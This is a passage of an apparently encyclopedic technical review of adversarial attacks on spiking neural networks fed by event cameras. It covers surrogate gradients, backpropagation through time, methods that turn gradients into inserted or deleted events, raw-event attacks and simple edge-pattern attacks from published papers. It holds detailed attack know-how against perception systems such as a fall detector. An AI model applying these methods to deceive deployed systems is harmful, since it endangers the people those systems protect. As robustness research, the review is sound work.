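# Adversarial attacks on spiking neural networks for event-based vision sensors

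## Event cameras, spiking networks and what an attacker can change

An adversarial attack on event-based vision is a deliberate, usually small change to an event camera's output that makes a neural network give the wrong answer. An event camera, also called a dynamic vision sensor (DVS), records changes in brightness instead of taking pictures at fixed intervals. Each pixel independently sends a short message, called an event, when its brightness has risen or fallen by enough. Engineers often pair event cameras with spiking neural networks (SNNs), whose neurons add up input over time and send a one-bit spike when the total crosses a threshold. Both do little work while the scene is still, so together they can run on very little power.

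In *Adversarial attacks on spiking convolutional neural networks for event-based vision* (2022), Büchel, Lenz and colleagues attacked a network that recognises hand and arm gestures. They cut recordings of people waving, clapping or drawing circles in the air into 200-millisecond slices. For each slice, an algorithm searched for a small set of events to add or remove that would change the network's classification. In one configuration, the search succeeded on 99.87% of the slices that the network had classified correctly, with a median of 200 changed events. The algorithm removed very few events, so the altered slices kept almost all of the original gesture.

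All of this was done in simulation, with stored recordings and complete knowledge of the network. An attacker facing a real camera cannot insert individual events, and a chip does not process events quite as a simulation does. How far the results hold outside simulation depends on how the sensor, the network and the data format work.

### How a pixel produces events

Each pixel holds a reference brightness and continuously compares the present brightness with it, as Cimarelli, Millan-Romera and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware, Algorithms, and Applications of the Neuromorphic Vision Sensor*, describe. The comparison runs on a logarithmic scale. Write I for the light intensity at pixel (x, y), t₀ for the time of that pixel's last event, and C for the threshold. The pixel emits an event at time t when

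|log I(x, y, t) − log I(x, y, t₀)| ≥ C

The polarity p is positive if the brightness rose and negative if it fell. The pixel then compares later brightness with this new level. Each event has four values, (x, y, t, p), and a recording is a list of events in time order.

Because of the logarithm, only the ratio of the two brightness levels matters. With C = 0.2 (in natural logarithms), a pixel fires after a rise of about 22%, whether the room is dim or bright. A still scene under steady light produces only noise, so a printed pattern that can fool an ordinary camera would have no effect on a stationary event camera until the pattern moved or the lighting changed.

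Timestamps have a resolution of one microsecond. The DVS128, the camera used for the gesture recordings, has 128 by 128 pixels and typically sends about 100,000 events per second. Newer sensors have far more pixels. One widely used file format stores each event in 40 bits: eight for x, eight for y, one for the polarity and 23 for the time. An attacker can add an event to a recording in this format by writing five more bytes.

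### The spiking neuron

In a simulation, time advances in steps. The standard model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, write in roughly this form:

u(t) = β · u(t−1) · (1 − s(t−1)) + Σⱼ wⱼ xⱼ(t) + b

s(t) = 1 if u(t) ≥ V, and 0 otherwise

Here u is the membrane potential, the neuron's running total. Each xⱼ(t) is 1 if input j delivered a spike in step t, wⱼ is the weight of that input, b is a constant bias, V is the threshold and s(t) is the neuron's output. The factor (1 − s(t−1)) resets the old total to zero after a spike. The leak β, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the total that carries over from one step to the next. Setting β = 1 gives the integrate-and-fire neuron without leak, which Büchel and colleagues used because their chip has neurons of that kind.

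The leak makes a neuron sensitive to the time between input spikes. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 1 might receive two spikes from an input with weight 0.6. Without leak, the total reaches 1.2 and the neuron fires, however far apart the spikes are. With β = 0.9, the neuron still fires if the spikes arrive in consecutive steps, because the total reaches 0.54 + 0.6 = 1.14. If they arrive ten steps apart, the first contribution shrinks to about 0.21, the total peaks at 0.81, and the neuron does not fire. Shifting one event in time can therefore change whether a leaky neuron fires, without adding or deleting any events.

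Such shifts can also affect neurons without leak, because weights can be negative. Inputs of +0.6, +0.6 and −0.6, in that order, make the neuron fire at the second step. If the negative input comes second, the total never passes 0.6 and the neuron does not fire.

The last layer of a classifying network usually has one neuron per class. The network's answer is the class k with the largest spike count over the whole recording, Nₖ = Σₜ sₖ(t). If the right class ends on 14 spikes and the runner-up on 12, an attacker can change the answer by getting three more spikes from the runner-up's neuron. Because counts are whole numbers, most very small changes to the input don't affect them. This leaves the attacker with no slope to show which event to change, so the attacker has to use a surrogate gradient, a smooth substitute for the derivative of the spike function.

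### From a stream to a grid

To simulate a network step by step, researchers sort the events into short time bins, one per step. This produces a grid with one cell for every combination of time bin, polarity and pixel. Each cell stores either the number of events that fell into it (an integer grid) or only whether there was at least one (a binary grid). Büchel and colleagues used binary grids for their main simulations, dividing recordings of handwritten digits, about 300 ms long, into 60 bins of 5 ms, and the 200 ms gesture slices into 20 bins of 10 ms.

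These grids are large and mostly empty, and an attacker can in principle flip any cell. A digit recording at 34 by 34 pixels with 60 bins and two polarities has 138,720 cells but only about 4,170 events on average, so at most 3% of the cells hold anything. A gesture slice at the camera's full resolution has 655,360 cells.

A binary grid loses the number of events in each cell, and both binary and integer grids lose each event's exact time within the bin. Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property*, state the second loss as an exact result. If an event moves to another moment in the same time window and keeps its pixel and polarity, the window's count stays the same, so the integer grid does not change. No network or detector that receives only the grid can respond to such a move. A network that works with finer time steps can, and Dipu and colleagues exploit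 this difference.

Event cameras don't group events into time bins, and neither do some of the chips. On Speck, a SynSense chip that Büchel and colleagues tested, neurons update when an input arrives, without time steps. Yet almost every published attack starts from a grid. Yu and colleagues describe the usual attack on binary grids as scoring the cells, selecting some up to a limit, and flipping them. Among the earlier attacks they list, GSAttack is an exception that alters the raw events. An attack computed on a grid only specifies that an extra event belongs somewhere in a bin of, say, 10 ms, so replaying it in continuous time requires choosing the exact microsecond.

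### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip is a processor built to run spiking networks, and it computes mainly when spikes arrive. Speck puts the event sensor and the processor on one piece of silicon and draws less than a milliwatt when idle, according to Cimarelli and colleagues. Khacef, Weidel and colleagues (2025) built a larger system, described in *Privacy-preserving fall detection at the edge using Sony IMX636 event-based vision sensor*, which connects a Sony sensor of 1280 by 720 pixels to Intel's Loihi 2 research chip to detect when an elderly person falls. A small programmable circuit between the two crops the picture, reduces it to 160 by 160 pixels and assigns each event to a time step. Loihi 2 has asynchronous circuits, but all its neurons compute within the same global step, so both the deployed system and the simulation use time bins. The most accurate model that fitted on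 one chip did not use integrate-and-fire neurons, and it reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed falls and false alarms) of 84% at about 90 milliwatts. The best integrate-and-fire network reached 58%, and the version with one-bit spikes reached 52%. Khacef and colleagues confirmed that live events pass through the connection into the chip, but they measured speed and power with stored recordings sent from a computer.

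Most attacks in the literature target networks of integrate-and-fire neurons with one-bit spikes, but in this system a different kind of network scored much higher on detection. Attack results on one kind of network may not carry over to the other.

### What counts as a small change

Write X for the grid, δ for the change and C(X) for the class that the network assigns. Büchel and colleagues look for the smallest change that alters the answer:

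minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(X + δ) ≠ C(X)

Yu and colleagues fix a limit ε in advance and push the network's error as high as possible within it:

maximise L(f(X + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the network, y the correct label and L the loss, the measure of error that training normally reduces. In both versions X + δ must still be a possible grid, with only zeros and ones, or only whole numbers from zero up. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce a particular one.

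An attack that minimises the change can keep searching until it succeeds, so its success rate tends towards 100% and the useful measure is the size of the change. When the attack has a fixed limit on the size of the change, the useful measure is the success rate. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the size of the change is reported with it.

The size ‖δ‖ depends on the norm. On event data the three usual ones have concrete meanings:

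- L-infinity is the largest change in any single cell. On an integer grid, a limit of 1 allows one event more or less per cell, but in every cell at once. For a gesture slice that could mean more than 600,000 extra events.
- L1 is the sum of all the changes, which is the total number of events added and removed.
- L0 is the number of cells changed. Five extra events in one cell count as one.

On a binary grid, most of these distinctions disappear. Every entry of δ is −1, 0 or 1, so L1 and L0 are the same number. L-infinity equals 1 for any change, so a limit on it either rules out every change or allows them all. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), which covers attacks that raise a network's energy use, also notes that a norm limit on such an input reduces to a count of flips. L0 is therefore the natural measure of perturbation size. On integer grids, Yu and colleagues report, L-infinity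 is the common choice. This habit comes from work on photographs, where a tiny change to every pixel is hard for a person to notice, but an extra event in every cell is not tiny in the same sense.

L0 ignores whether the changed events are scattered or packed into one corner. It also counts a shift in timing as two changes, because moving one event to another bin empties one cell and fills another. For attacks on timing, Yu and colleagues apply the norms to the shifts themselves, so L0 counts the events moved. The significance of an absolute count also depends on the sensor. In the fall-detection recordings, a walking person produced about a million events per second on average, so 200 events would be a thousandth of a 200 ms slice. The gesture result therefore doesn't show how many events an attacker would need there.

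The attack success rate is the share of originally correctly classified samples that the attack makes the network misclassify. Büchel and colleagues and Dipu and colleagues both use this definition. The restriction to originally correct samples matters because the networks are often mediocre. The gesture network in the opening example had a test accuracy of 84.2%, so it would misclassify 158 of 1,000 samples without an attack. If an attack made the network misclassify 800 of the other 842, the success rate would be 95% and the accuracy under attack would be 4.2%.

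### The two main datasets

Much of the evidence rests on two sets of recordings, N-MNIST and DVS Gesture. In *Converting Static Image Datasets to Spiking Neuromorphic Datasets Using Saccades*, Orchard, Jayawant and colleagues (2015) made N-MNIST from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. A stationary event camera records nothing from a still image, so they displayed each digit on a monitor and mounted the sensor on a motorised head 23 cm away. The head traced a triangle in three movements of 100 ms each. Each recording lasts about 300 ms and contains roughly equal numbers of positive and negative events. *Skimming Digits*, a paper on classifying the recordings, explains that they are 34 by 34 pixels, larger than the original 28 by 28 digits, to leave room for the movement. N-MNIST has 60,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples.

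DVS Gesture, which some papers call IBM Gesture, contains recordings of real movement. Amir, Taba and colleagues describe it in *A Low Power, Fully Event-Based Gesture Recognition System*. They used the 128 by 128 pixel DVS128 camera to record 29 people against a stationary background under three kinds of lighting. Each person made 11 gestures of about six seconds: waving, clapping, large arm circles in both directions, forearm rolling, air guitar, air drums, and one they invented. The dataset has 1,342 samples. Recordings of 23 people are used for training and those of the other six for testing, so the test measures how well a network generalizes to new people. Attack studies often use short slices of these recordings, as in the opening example.

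N-MNIST and DVS Gesture differ in how much the timing of events helps classification. In N-MNIST, the motors made the same three movements for every digit, so the order of events mostly reflects the motors. In DVS Gesture, clockwise and counter-clockwise arm circles leave nearly the same ring when all their events are added up, and only the motion separates them. Iyer, Chua and Li (2021), in *Is Neuromorphic MNIST Neuromorphic?*, measured this difference by summing each recording's events over time into one still image and training an ordinary, non-spiking network on the images. Accuracy on N-MNIST was 99.23%, about as good as the best spiking networks that used the full timing. On DVS Gesture, without the invented gestures, it was 71.01%, while Amir and colleagues had reached 96.49% with timing.

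The lost timing may not explain the whole 25-point gap, since Iyer and colleagues reused the small network they had designed for the digits. The 71% from still images is high because where the events occur reveals much about the gesture. For example, a right-hand wave happens on one side of the picture and a left-hand wave on the other. Büchel and colleagues noticed that their own network relied heavily on location and failed to recognise a right-hand wave after a substantial shift.

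An attack that fools a network on N-MNIST may therefore do little more than fool a digit classifier on a blurry image. The dataset can still be used to compare attacks that add and remove events. Showing that an attack defeats a network's ability to recognize motion requires the gesture data, preferably pairs like the two arm circles.

### What the attacker can reach

Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, use the standard security terms for how much an attacker knows: a white-box attacker knows the whole system, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can only observe which outputs follow from which inputs. In the attacks described here, a white-box attacker has the network's structure and weights and can compute gradients through it, as Büchel and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both assume.

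Access to the data is a separate matter, and for event cameras a more important one. Nearly all simulated attacks assume that the attacker has the complete recording in memory and can add or delete events at any pixel and any microsecond before the network receives it. The attacker can also take as long as necessary. The attack in the opening example took a median of 2.4 seconds to process 200 ms of gesture, twelve times as long as the gesture itself, so the same procedure would work on a stored file but is too slow for a live stream.

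An attacker who controls the sensor or its driver (the software or circuitry that passes events to the network) can still add, delete and delay individual events, but must do so as they arrive, without knowing what comes next. What the attacker gains depends on how the system is built. In the fall detector, the attacker would have to tamper with the circuit between sensor and chip. The detector does not use event timestamps in live operation, so rewriting them would achieve nothing, but holding events back until the next time step would change the input. Yu and colleagues argue that timing attacks are realistic because real sensors have timing noise anyway. That noise may make small shifts hard to spot, but an attacker still needs access to the stream to choose which events shift.

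Most attackers could change only the scene, by shining a light or moving an object in front of the camera. Under the pixel equation above, they can cause events only by changing the brightness, and that change usually affects neighbouring pixels too. They can't delete events directly, but they can prevent some by blocking the view or altering the light. Büchel and colleagues suggest that a light-emitting device in the camera's field of view is the more realistic threat. They tested the idea by adding patches of events to recordings and left real-world patches for future work. Ordinary lamps already cause unwanted events, and Amir and colleagues chose their lighting partly to control for the flicker of fluorescent tubes. Sony's sensor in the fall detector has on-board circuits that suppress flicker, filter events and limit their rate. An attacker using a flashing light would have to get past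 those circuits, but one who edits the recording afterwards would not.

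## How a gradient is computed through spikes and turned into events

A white-box attacker needs to know which changes to the input would push the network towards a wrong answer. Testing them one at a time is slow, because a digit recording in 60 bins has 138,720 cells and each trial requires another run of the network. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and gives an estimate of the effect of changing each cell. The gradient consists of one derivative per cell, ∂L/∂x, where L is the loss and x is the cell's content. If the derivative is positive, a small increase in x raises the loss.

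For photographs, the rest is easy. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps and, after each one, pulls the image back within the allowed distance of the original.

Neither method works without changes on a spiking network that receives events. The derivative of a spike is zero or undefined. The gradient is real-valued, but each event is either present or absent. A camera's events also arrive in continuous time, while the gradient is computed over time bins.

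### Surrogate gradients

A neuron's output s is a step function of its potential u, with the jump at the threshold V. The slope ds/du is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. By the chain rule, ds/du is a factor in the derivative of the loss with respect to every input. The true gradient is therefore zero for almost any recording, even one in which a single extra event would change the network's answer.

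The usual remedy is to compute the spikes with the hard threshold but replace ds/du in the backward pass with a smooth function g(u), the surrogate gradient. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network trained this way, with g(u) = 0.3 / (1 + (π(u − V))²). This function peaks at the threshold V and falls off on both sides, so most of the gradient passes through neurons that nearly fired or only just fired. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists rectangular, triangular and exponential curves as other common choices.

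For example, take a neuron with no leak, a threshold of 1 and two inputs, A with weight 0.6 and B with weight 0.3. In step 1, each input delivers one event. The potential rises to 0.9, so the neuron does not fire. An attacker wants it to fire in step 2, when neither input is active. At a potential of 0.9, the triangular surrogate g(u) = max(0, 1 − |u − 1|) equals 0.9. Multiplying this value by each input's weight gives the derivative for a further event, which is 0.54 for A and 0.27 for B.

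These derivatives rank the inputs correctly by weight, but they don't predict how much an added event would change the output. Adding an event from A brings the potential to 1.5, and adding one from B brings it to 1.2. The neuron fires either way, so the output changes by 1. A third input with weight 0.05 would have a derivative of 0.045, but adding one event from it wouldn't change the output.

The choice of surrogate matters more when the potential is further from the threshold. The table below gives g(u) for three surrogates and three potentials of the same neuron. The potential is 0.6 when only A's event has arrived, and −0.1 when both events have arrived along with one from an inhibitory input of weight −1.

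| Surrogate (threshold 1) | Shape | u = 0.9 | u = 0.6 | u = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular | 2 between 0.75 and 1.25, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangular | falls from 1 at the threshold to 0 at a distance of 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Arctangent | 1 / (1 + π²(u − 1)²) | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

At −0.1, two more events from A would make the neuron fire, but the rectangular and triangular surrogates both give a gradient of zero.

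### Backpropagation through time

An event can affect the network's output long after it arrives, because each neuron's membrane potential carries over from one time step to the next. Backpropagation through time accounts for this by treating each time step as another layer of the network and applying the chain rule from the last step back to the first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020) used this method to attack spiking networks directly in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*. Earlier researchers had computed the gradient on a non-spiking network with the same weights, which loses the timing of the spikes.

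Write d(t) for ∂L/∂u(t), the effect on the loss of a small change in a neuron's potential at step t. Write c(t) for the effect of the neuron's spike on the loss through the next layer. For the leaky neuron with leak β and reset to zero, the rule is

d(t) = g(u(t)) · [c(t) − β · u(t) · d(t+1)] + β · (1 − s(t)) · d(t+1)

The term with c(t) accounts for the spike's effect through the next layer. The term −β · u(t) · d(t+1) accounts for the reset, because a spike stops the accumulated potential from reaching the next step. The last term accounts for the potential that carries over, and it is zero if the neuron fired. The calculation starts at the last step, with d = 0 beyond the end of the recording, and works backward through the steps and layers. At the input, the derivative for cell j in step t is the sum of wᵢⱼ · dᵢ(t) over all first-layer neurons i that the cell feeds.

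The leak limits how far back in time the gradient reaches. Liang and colleagues used β = 0.3 and 5 ms bins for their handwritten digits. Along the carry-over path alone, the gradient shrinks to 0.3⁵, or about 0.2% of its value, over five steps (25 ms). Anything earlier can influence the result only through spikes it helped trigger, and each of those spikes multiplies the gradient by another factor of g.

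### Gradients that vanish before the input

Every path from the loss to the input passes through at least one spiking neuron in each layer, and the gradient along the path is a product that includes g for each of these neurons. A path contributes nothing if any factor is zero, so if every path contains a zero, the input gradient is zero and the attacker learns nothing from it.

Liang and colleagues found that the input gradient is often zero. They used a rectangular surrogate of width 0.5 around a threshold of 0.3, so gradients pass only through neurons with potentials between 0.05 and 0.55. A neuron that has received no input sits at 0, just outside that range, and in sparse event data many neurons receive little input. Of 500 N-MNIST recordings, 130 had an input gradient of exactly zero at the first step of the attack when the network was trained with mean squared error, and 256 did with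 cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification. On CIFAR10-DVS, a dataset of event recordings of small photographs, the numbers were 41 with mean squared error and 32 with cross-entropy, so cross-entropy does not always make the problem worse.

On the digits, random changes to the input often failed to get the attack out of this state when the network had been trained with cross-entropy. Liang and colleagues noticed that firing in the last hidden layer of these networks increased as the attack went on and then stopped changing. They suspected that the extra spikes widened the region in which the gradient is zero. They therefore raised that layer's firing threshold while computing the attack, then tested the result on the unaltered network. The attacker can compute the gradient on a modified copy because it only has to be a useful guide.

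The attacker can also choose a different loss. To avoid vanishing gradients, *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Lun et al., 2025) uses the gap between the output for the right class and the highest output for any other class. The attack succeeds when the gap closes. Adding this loss to a simple version of the paper's attack raised the success rate on CIFAR10-DVS from 69% to 72%.

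A wider surrogate lets more gradient through, but it also gives weight to neurons that no single event could bring to the threshold. Lun and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because gradients vanish when the surrogate is too sharp and are mismatched when it is too flat. Büchel and colleagues attributed Liang and colleagues' zero gradients to their choice of surrogate and used a different one. Büchel and colleagues' attack still needed a minimum step size to keep the gradient from vanishing near the decision boundary.

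Some researchers have tried to use weak gradients as a defence. *MPD-SGR* (2025) describes a training method that moves the neurons' potentials out of the range where the surrogate is above zero. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) traces zeros in the input gradient to convolutions, batch normalization, max pooling and the arctangent surrogate, and suggests that these zeros hinder attacks. But a zero gradient under one surrogate does not prove that the network is robust, because an attack that uses another surrogate might succeed. Researchers call this problem gradient masking.

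### A surrogate fitted to the network

A chip needs the weights and thresholds to run the finished network, but it doesn't need the surrogate because it never computes a derivative. Lun and colleagues therefore assume that someone who gets hold of a neuromorphic device can read out the network but not the surrogate used in training. The network may also have been trained without a surrogate. Büchel and colleagues trained their digit network as an ordinary network on summed events and copied the weights into spiking neurons, so only the attack used a surrogate.

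Knowing which surrogate was used in training would not help the attacker much. Lun and colleagues trained six versions of a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, each with a different surrogate, and attacked each version with six surrogates. Against the version trained with a rectangular surrogate, a one-step attack using the same surrogate succeeded on 52% of the images. The attack succeeded on 27% when it used a rectangle half as wide, and on 69% when it used the arctangent. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) reports a similar result for seven surrogates on still images. The choice of attack surrogate had a large effect on success, although earlier work had found that the choice of surrogate matters little for training. The worst surrogate differed between experiments.

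A plausible reason is that a good width depends on how widely the potentials are spread, which varies between networks. Lun and colleagues' potential-dependent surrogate gradient measures that spread while the network runs and sets the width accordingly. The derivation starts by asking how often a random disturbance of the potential would change the neuron's output. Let h be the step function, z a random number and k a scale. The estimated slope is

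G = z · [h(u + zk − V) − h(u − zk − V)] / (2k)

If the disturbance zk is too small to reach the threshold from u, both values of h are the same and G is zero. Otherwise G is |z| / (2k). Lun and colleagues assume that the potentials follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the disturbed potentials should have roughly the same distribution as the originals. This leads them to set k = σ and to draw z from a standard normal distribution. The average of G is then

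g(u) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) · exp(−(u − V)² / (2σ²))

This is a bell curve centred on the threshold, and its width, σ, equals the spread of the potentials. For a neuron whose potential is 1 below its threshold, g is about 0.0005 if σ = 0.25 and about 0.24 if σ = 1. A potential hardly ever moves that far in the network with σ = 0.25, but it often does in the one with σ = 1, so an attacker has good reason to consider the neuron there.

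The derivation is exact only for potentials near their average. Most neurons fire much less than half the time, so this average lies well below the threshold. As a result, most of the gradient came from neurons just below the threshold, and an attack would concentrate on making silent neurons fire and neglect firing neurons that it could silence. Lun and colleagues corrected this by moving the curve up by 0.5σ. They chose the size of the shift by experiment. Success rose with the shift at first, then fell when the shift became too large.

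This surrogate worked best against all six CIFAR-10 networks, with success rates of about 80% to 85%. Results on event data were mixed. On N-MNIST, with fewer than 800 changed cells allowed, replacing the training surrogate with this one raised the success rate of Lun and colleagues' own attack from 93% to 99%. But when they used it in SpikeFool, the attack by Büchel and colleagues, the success rate fell from 93% to 27%. A surrogate that works well in one attack may be a poor choice in another, so a failed attack with a single surrogate is weak evidence about the network's robustness.

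### From a real number to an event

Even a perfect gradient would not determine which events to add. In the example, the derivatives for a further event are 0.54 for A and 0.27 for B. If the attacker takes a step of half of each derivative, the two empty cells go from 0 to 0.27 and 0.135. A binary grid can hold only 0 or 1, so both values are rounded back to 0. This leaves the input unchanged, although adding either event would have made the neuron fire.

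One solution is to store a real number for every cell, round only the copy given to the network, and add each new step to the stored values. In the example, the first step doesn't change the rounded input, so the gradient stays the same. The second step brings A to 0.54 and B to 0.27. A now rounds to 1, which adds the event, and the neuron fires.

Rounding requires another substitution in the backward pass because it is also a step function with zero slope. The straight-through estimator ignores the rounding and passes the gradient for the rounded value unchanged to the stored value. Büchel and colleagues used this estimator in a version of PGD for adversarial training, while SpikeFool rounds its result at each iteration.

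#### The gradient-to-spike converter

Liang and colleagues convert the gradient itself into whole events, in three operations:

1. Probabilistic sampling. The absolute values of the gradient, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, serve as probabilities for selecting cells. If the scaling divides by the largest value, A has probability 1 in the example and B has probability 0.5.
2. Sign extraction. Each selected cell gets +1 or −1 according to the sign of its gradient, and all the others get 0. The size of the gradient no longer matters.
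3. Overflow handling. Adding +1 to a cell that already holds an event would give 2, and adding −1 to an empty cell would give −1. In both cases the algorithm replaces the change with 0.

In the example, the empty cell for A in step 2 always gains an event, so the neuron fires after one round. The cells for step 1 also have positive derivatives, but they are already full, so selecting them has no effect.

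Sampling keeps the change small. On N-MNIST, up to about 1,000 of the 34,680 cells had a non-zero gradient, and sampling removed more than 96% of those. The attack then recomputes the gradient and repeats the procedure until the network makes a mistake, the change exceeds a limit, or 25 rounds have passed. Repetition matters more here than for photographs because the attacker can't make a change to a binary cell stronger, as they could with a pixel, and can only change more cells.

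When the whole gradient is zero, the attack has nothing to sample from, so Liang and colleagues use what they call a restricted spike flipper. It flips each cell with the same small probability γ, adding an event to empty cells and removing it from full ones, in the hope that the altered recording has a usable gradient. If γ is too small, the attack has to flip many times, and if it is too large, the change becomes conspicuous and the search may not converge. They recommend γ = 0.05. On their N-MNIST grid, this means about 1,700 random flips each time, mostly additions because most cells are empty. A full 300 ms recording has only about 4,170 events, so a vanished gradient makes the attack harder to hide.

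#### Testing the candidates

Lun and colleagues handle the mismatch between derivatives and whole events by using the gradient only to shortlist cells, then testing each one. Their attack drops cells where the indicated change is impossible, takes the ten with the largest gradients, and increases this number by ten in every round. It flips each shortlisted cell separately, runs the network, and measures how much the loss changes. It keeps the flips that help the attack.

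In the example, this test would show that A and B are equally good and that the input with weight 0.05 is useless. Each test requires a forward pass, though many can run in parallel. Testing every cell this way would be far too slow, so the gradient is still needed to choose which cells to test.

#### Gumbel-Softmax

The attacker can also search over probabilities instead of events. *Exploring Vulnerabilities in Spiking Neural Networks* (Yao, Zhao and Gu, 2024) does this in an attack that other papers call GSAttack. Each candidate position in the recording can have a negative event, no event, or a positive event. Each of these options j has a score αⱼ. The scores are real numbers, so the attacker can adjust them by small amounts.

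To turn scores into a choice, the method adds a random number gⱼ to each score and computes

p̂ⱼ = exp((αⱼ + gⱼ) / κ) / Σₗ exp((αₗ + gₗ) / κ)

The gⱼ are drawn from the Gumbel distribution, so option j has the highest total with probability proportional to exp(αⱼ). As the temperature κ approaches zero, one p̂ⱼ approaches 1 and the others approach 0.

The network receives a discrete choice for each position. In the backward pass, a straight-through estimator passes the gradient from that choice to the corresponding p̂ⱼ, and the chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the scores. The attack averages this gradient over several random samples before updating the scores. A low temperature κ keeps the p̂ⱼ close to real events but also flattens the formula almost everywhere, so choosing κ involves much the same trade-off as choosing the width of a surrogate.

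Yao and colleagues also ran the attack with fractional events, which no camera could produce. On N-MNIST, this made one network output the chosen wrong class for 100% of the samples, compared with 53% when the events had to be whole. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the discreteness of events rather than the network's resistance. Yu and colleagues use a related relaxation for timing attacks, which assigns probabilities to where each event moves.

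### What time bins leave out

These gradients are all computed per grid cell, so they can't distinguish between events in the same cell. Dipu and colleagues calculate how much detail this loses. Suppose a coarse time window consists of S fine bins and the grid stores only their sum. For every pixel, polarity and window, the grid then replaces S numbers with one, so S − 1 independent ways of changing the fine bins don't affect it. With eight fine bins per window, that is 87.5% of the possible directions of change.

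If the network runs on the fine bins, the gradient contains information about timing. Moving an event from bin s to bin s′ removes it from one cell and adds it to another, so the expected change in the loss is the difference between the two derivatives, G(s′) − G(s).

Finer time bins give the attack more cells to search. The 655,360 cells of a 200 ms gesture slice become about 3.3 million with the 100 bins that Büchel and colleagues used in their chip experiments. At the camera's full one-microsecond resolution, there would be about 6.6 billion cells, and backpropagation through time would have to cover 200,000 steps. Gradient attacks are too slow for real-time use even on ordinary grids, and *Timestep Compressed Attack on Spiking Neural Networks through Timestep Level Backpropagation* (2026) identifies the processing of many time steps as the main reason.

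The attacks also need more events when the bins are finer. Lun and colleagues attacked networks that divided the CIFAR10-DVS recordings into 5, 10 or 20 bins. The median number of changed cells in successful attacks rose from 86.5 to 303 and then to 2,570, and with 20 bins the attack failed on 11% of the samples. The total number of cells only doubled each time, so the share that had to be changed rose from 0.05% to 0.4%. One likely reason is that an event in one of 20 bins is a smaller part of the network's total input than an event in one of five. However, each setting had its own trained network, and the one with 20 bins was the most accurate (82.4%, against 76.5% with five), so the bin width may not explain the whole difference.

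Finally, if the target accepts only events, the attacker has to turn the altered grid back into a list of events. Büchel and colleagues compared the grids before and after the attack and inserted the new events into the original list, so the original events kept their exact times. They ignored deletions, which were rare. On N-MNIST, their attack added 28 events for each one it removed.

### Attacks on raw event lists

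Yao and colleagues argue that an attacker often cannot access the grid, because a finished product may convert events to a grid inside its software and accept only a list of events as input. Their attack therefore produces such a list directly.

Searching over every pixel and microsecond would be impractical, so the attack considers only positions and timestamps where events occur in either of two recordings. To make a network mistake a hand wave for an arm roll, it uses one recording of each gesture. Gumbel-Softmax then turns each candidate into a positive event, a negative event or no event. For two average N-MNIST recordings, this leaves about 8,300 three-way choices. A penalty on the total change discourages copying the second recording.

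The attack never changes an event's timestamp. It can delete an event, reverse its polarity or insert a new one at a time taken from the other recording, but it can't shift an event by a few microseconds. The networks in the experiments also group events into 16 frames before processing them, so two candidates with the same pixel and polarity in the same frame have the same effect. The microsecond precision of the output's timestamps comes from the two recordings and has almost no effect on the attack.

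*Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different timing problem, that an attacker may not know the target's latency setting. Designers can shorten the latency with which event data enter a spiking network to save energy. During the search for an attack, the method replaces the binary spikes with continuous values and randomly samples different latencies, adapting the sampling over time. Extra terms in the loss keep the result sparse and similar to a real recording. The paper reports higher success rates than earlier methods across a range of latencies.

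In *Generating Adversarial Events*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoid the grid by treating a recording as a point cloud, a set of points in space and time. They argue that attacks on event data are rare mainly because the usual conversions from events to network input are not differentiable. They study deep networks for event cameras in general, not spiking networks in particular.

### Exact gradients for event times

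In principle, an attacker could do without bins and differentiate with respect to the time of each event. Suppose that a neuron's potential u changes smoothly and crosses the threshold at time t\*. If an input event at time tⱼ moves slightly, the output spike moves with it, at the rate

∂t\*/∂tⱼ = −(∂u/∂tⱼ) / (∂u/∂t), evaluated at t = t\*

The formula describes only the timing of the spike, so it needs no surrogate, but it also gives no information about creating or removing a spike.

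This is a serious limitation for networks that answer by spike count, because a tiny shift in time almost never changes a count. In the simple neuron without leak, the potential jumps at each event, and the neuron spikes at the event that carries the potential over the threshold. Moving any other event slightly has no effect until it changes places with a neighbour. The exact gradient of the spike count is therefore zero almost everywhere, like the derivative of the step function. Exact event-time gradients would be more useful against a network whose answer depends on when its output neurons fire.

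A literature search found no published attack that uses such gradients on event-camera data. The nearest result was *Spike timing reshapes robustness against attacks in spiking neural networks* (Ding, Yu and Huang, 2023), which found that encoding information in the precise timing of spikes can make spiking networks more robust to various attacks.

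## Simulation experiments: adding and removing events

An attacker does not always need a gradient. Marchisio, Pira and colleagues (2021), in *DVS-Attacks*, fooled spiking networks by adding simple patterns of events near the edge of the picture and checking whether the answer changed. They tested four such patterns:

- The frame attack fills the cells of all the outermost pixels, with both polarities, in every time step.
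- The corner attack fills two pixels in the top left corner for the whole recording. If the network still gives the right answer, the attack tries the other corners. After all four, it adds another pixel and starts again.
- The dash attack always fills two neighbouring pixels, and moves along the picture until the network makes a mistake.
- The filter-aware dash attack also fills two neighbouring pixels at a time, but moves on to the next two after a set number of time steps. This keeps each pixel's event count low enough to get past a filter that removes unusually active pixels.

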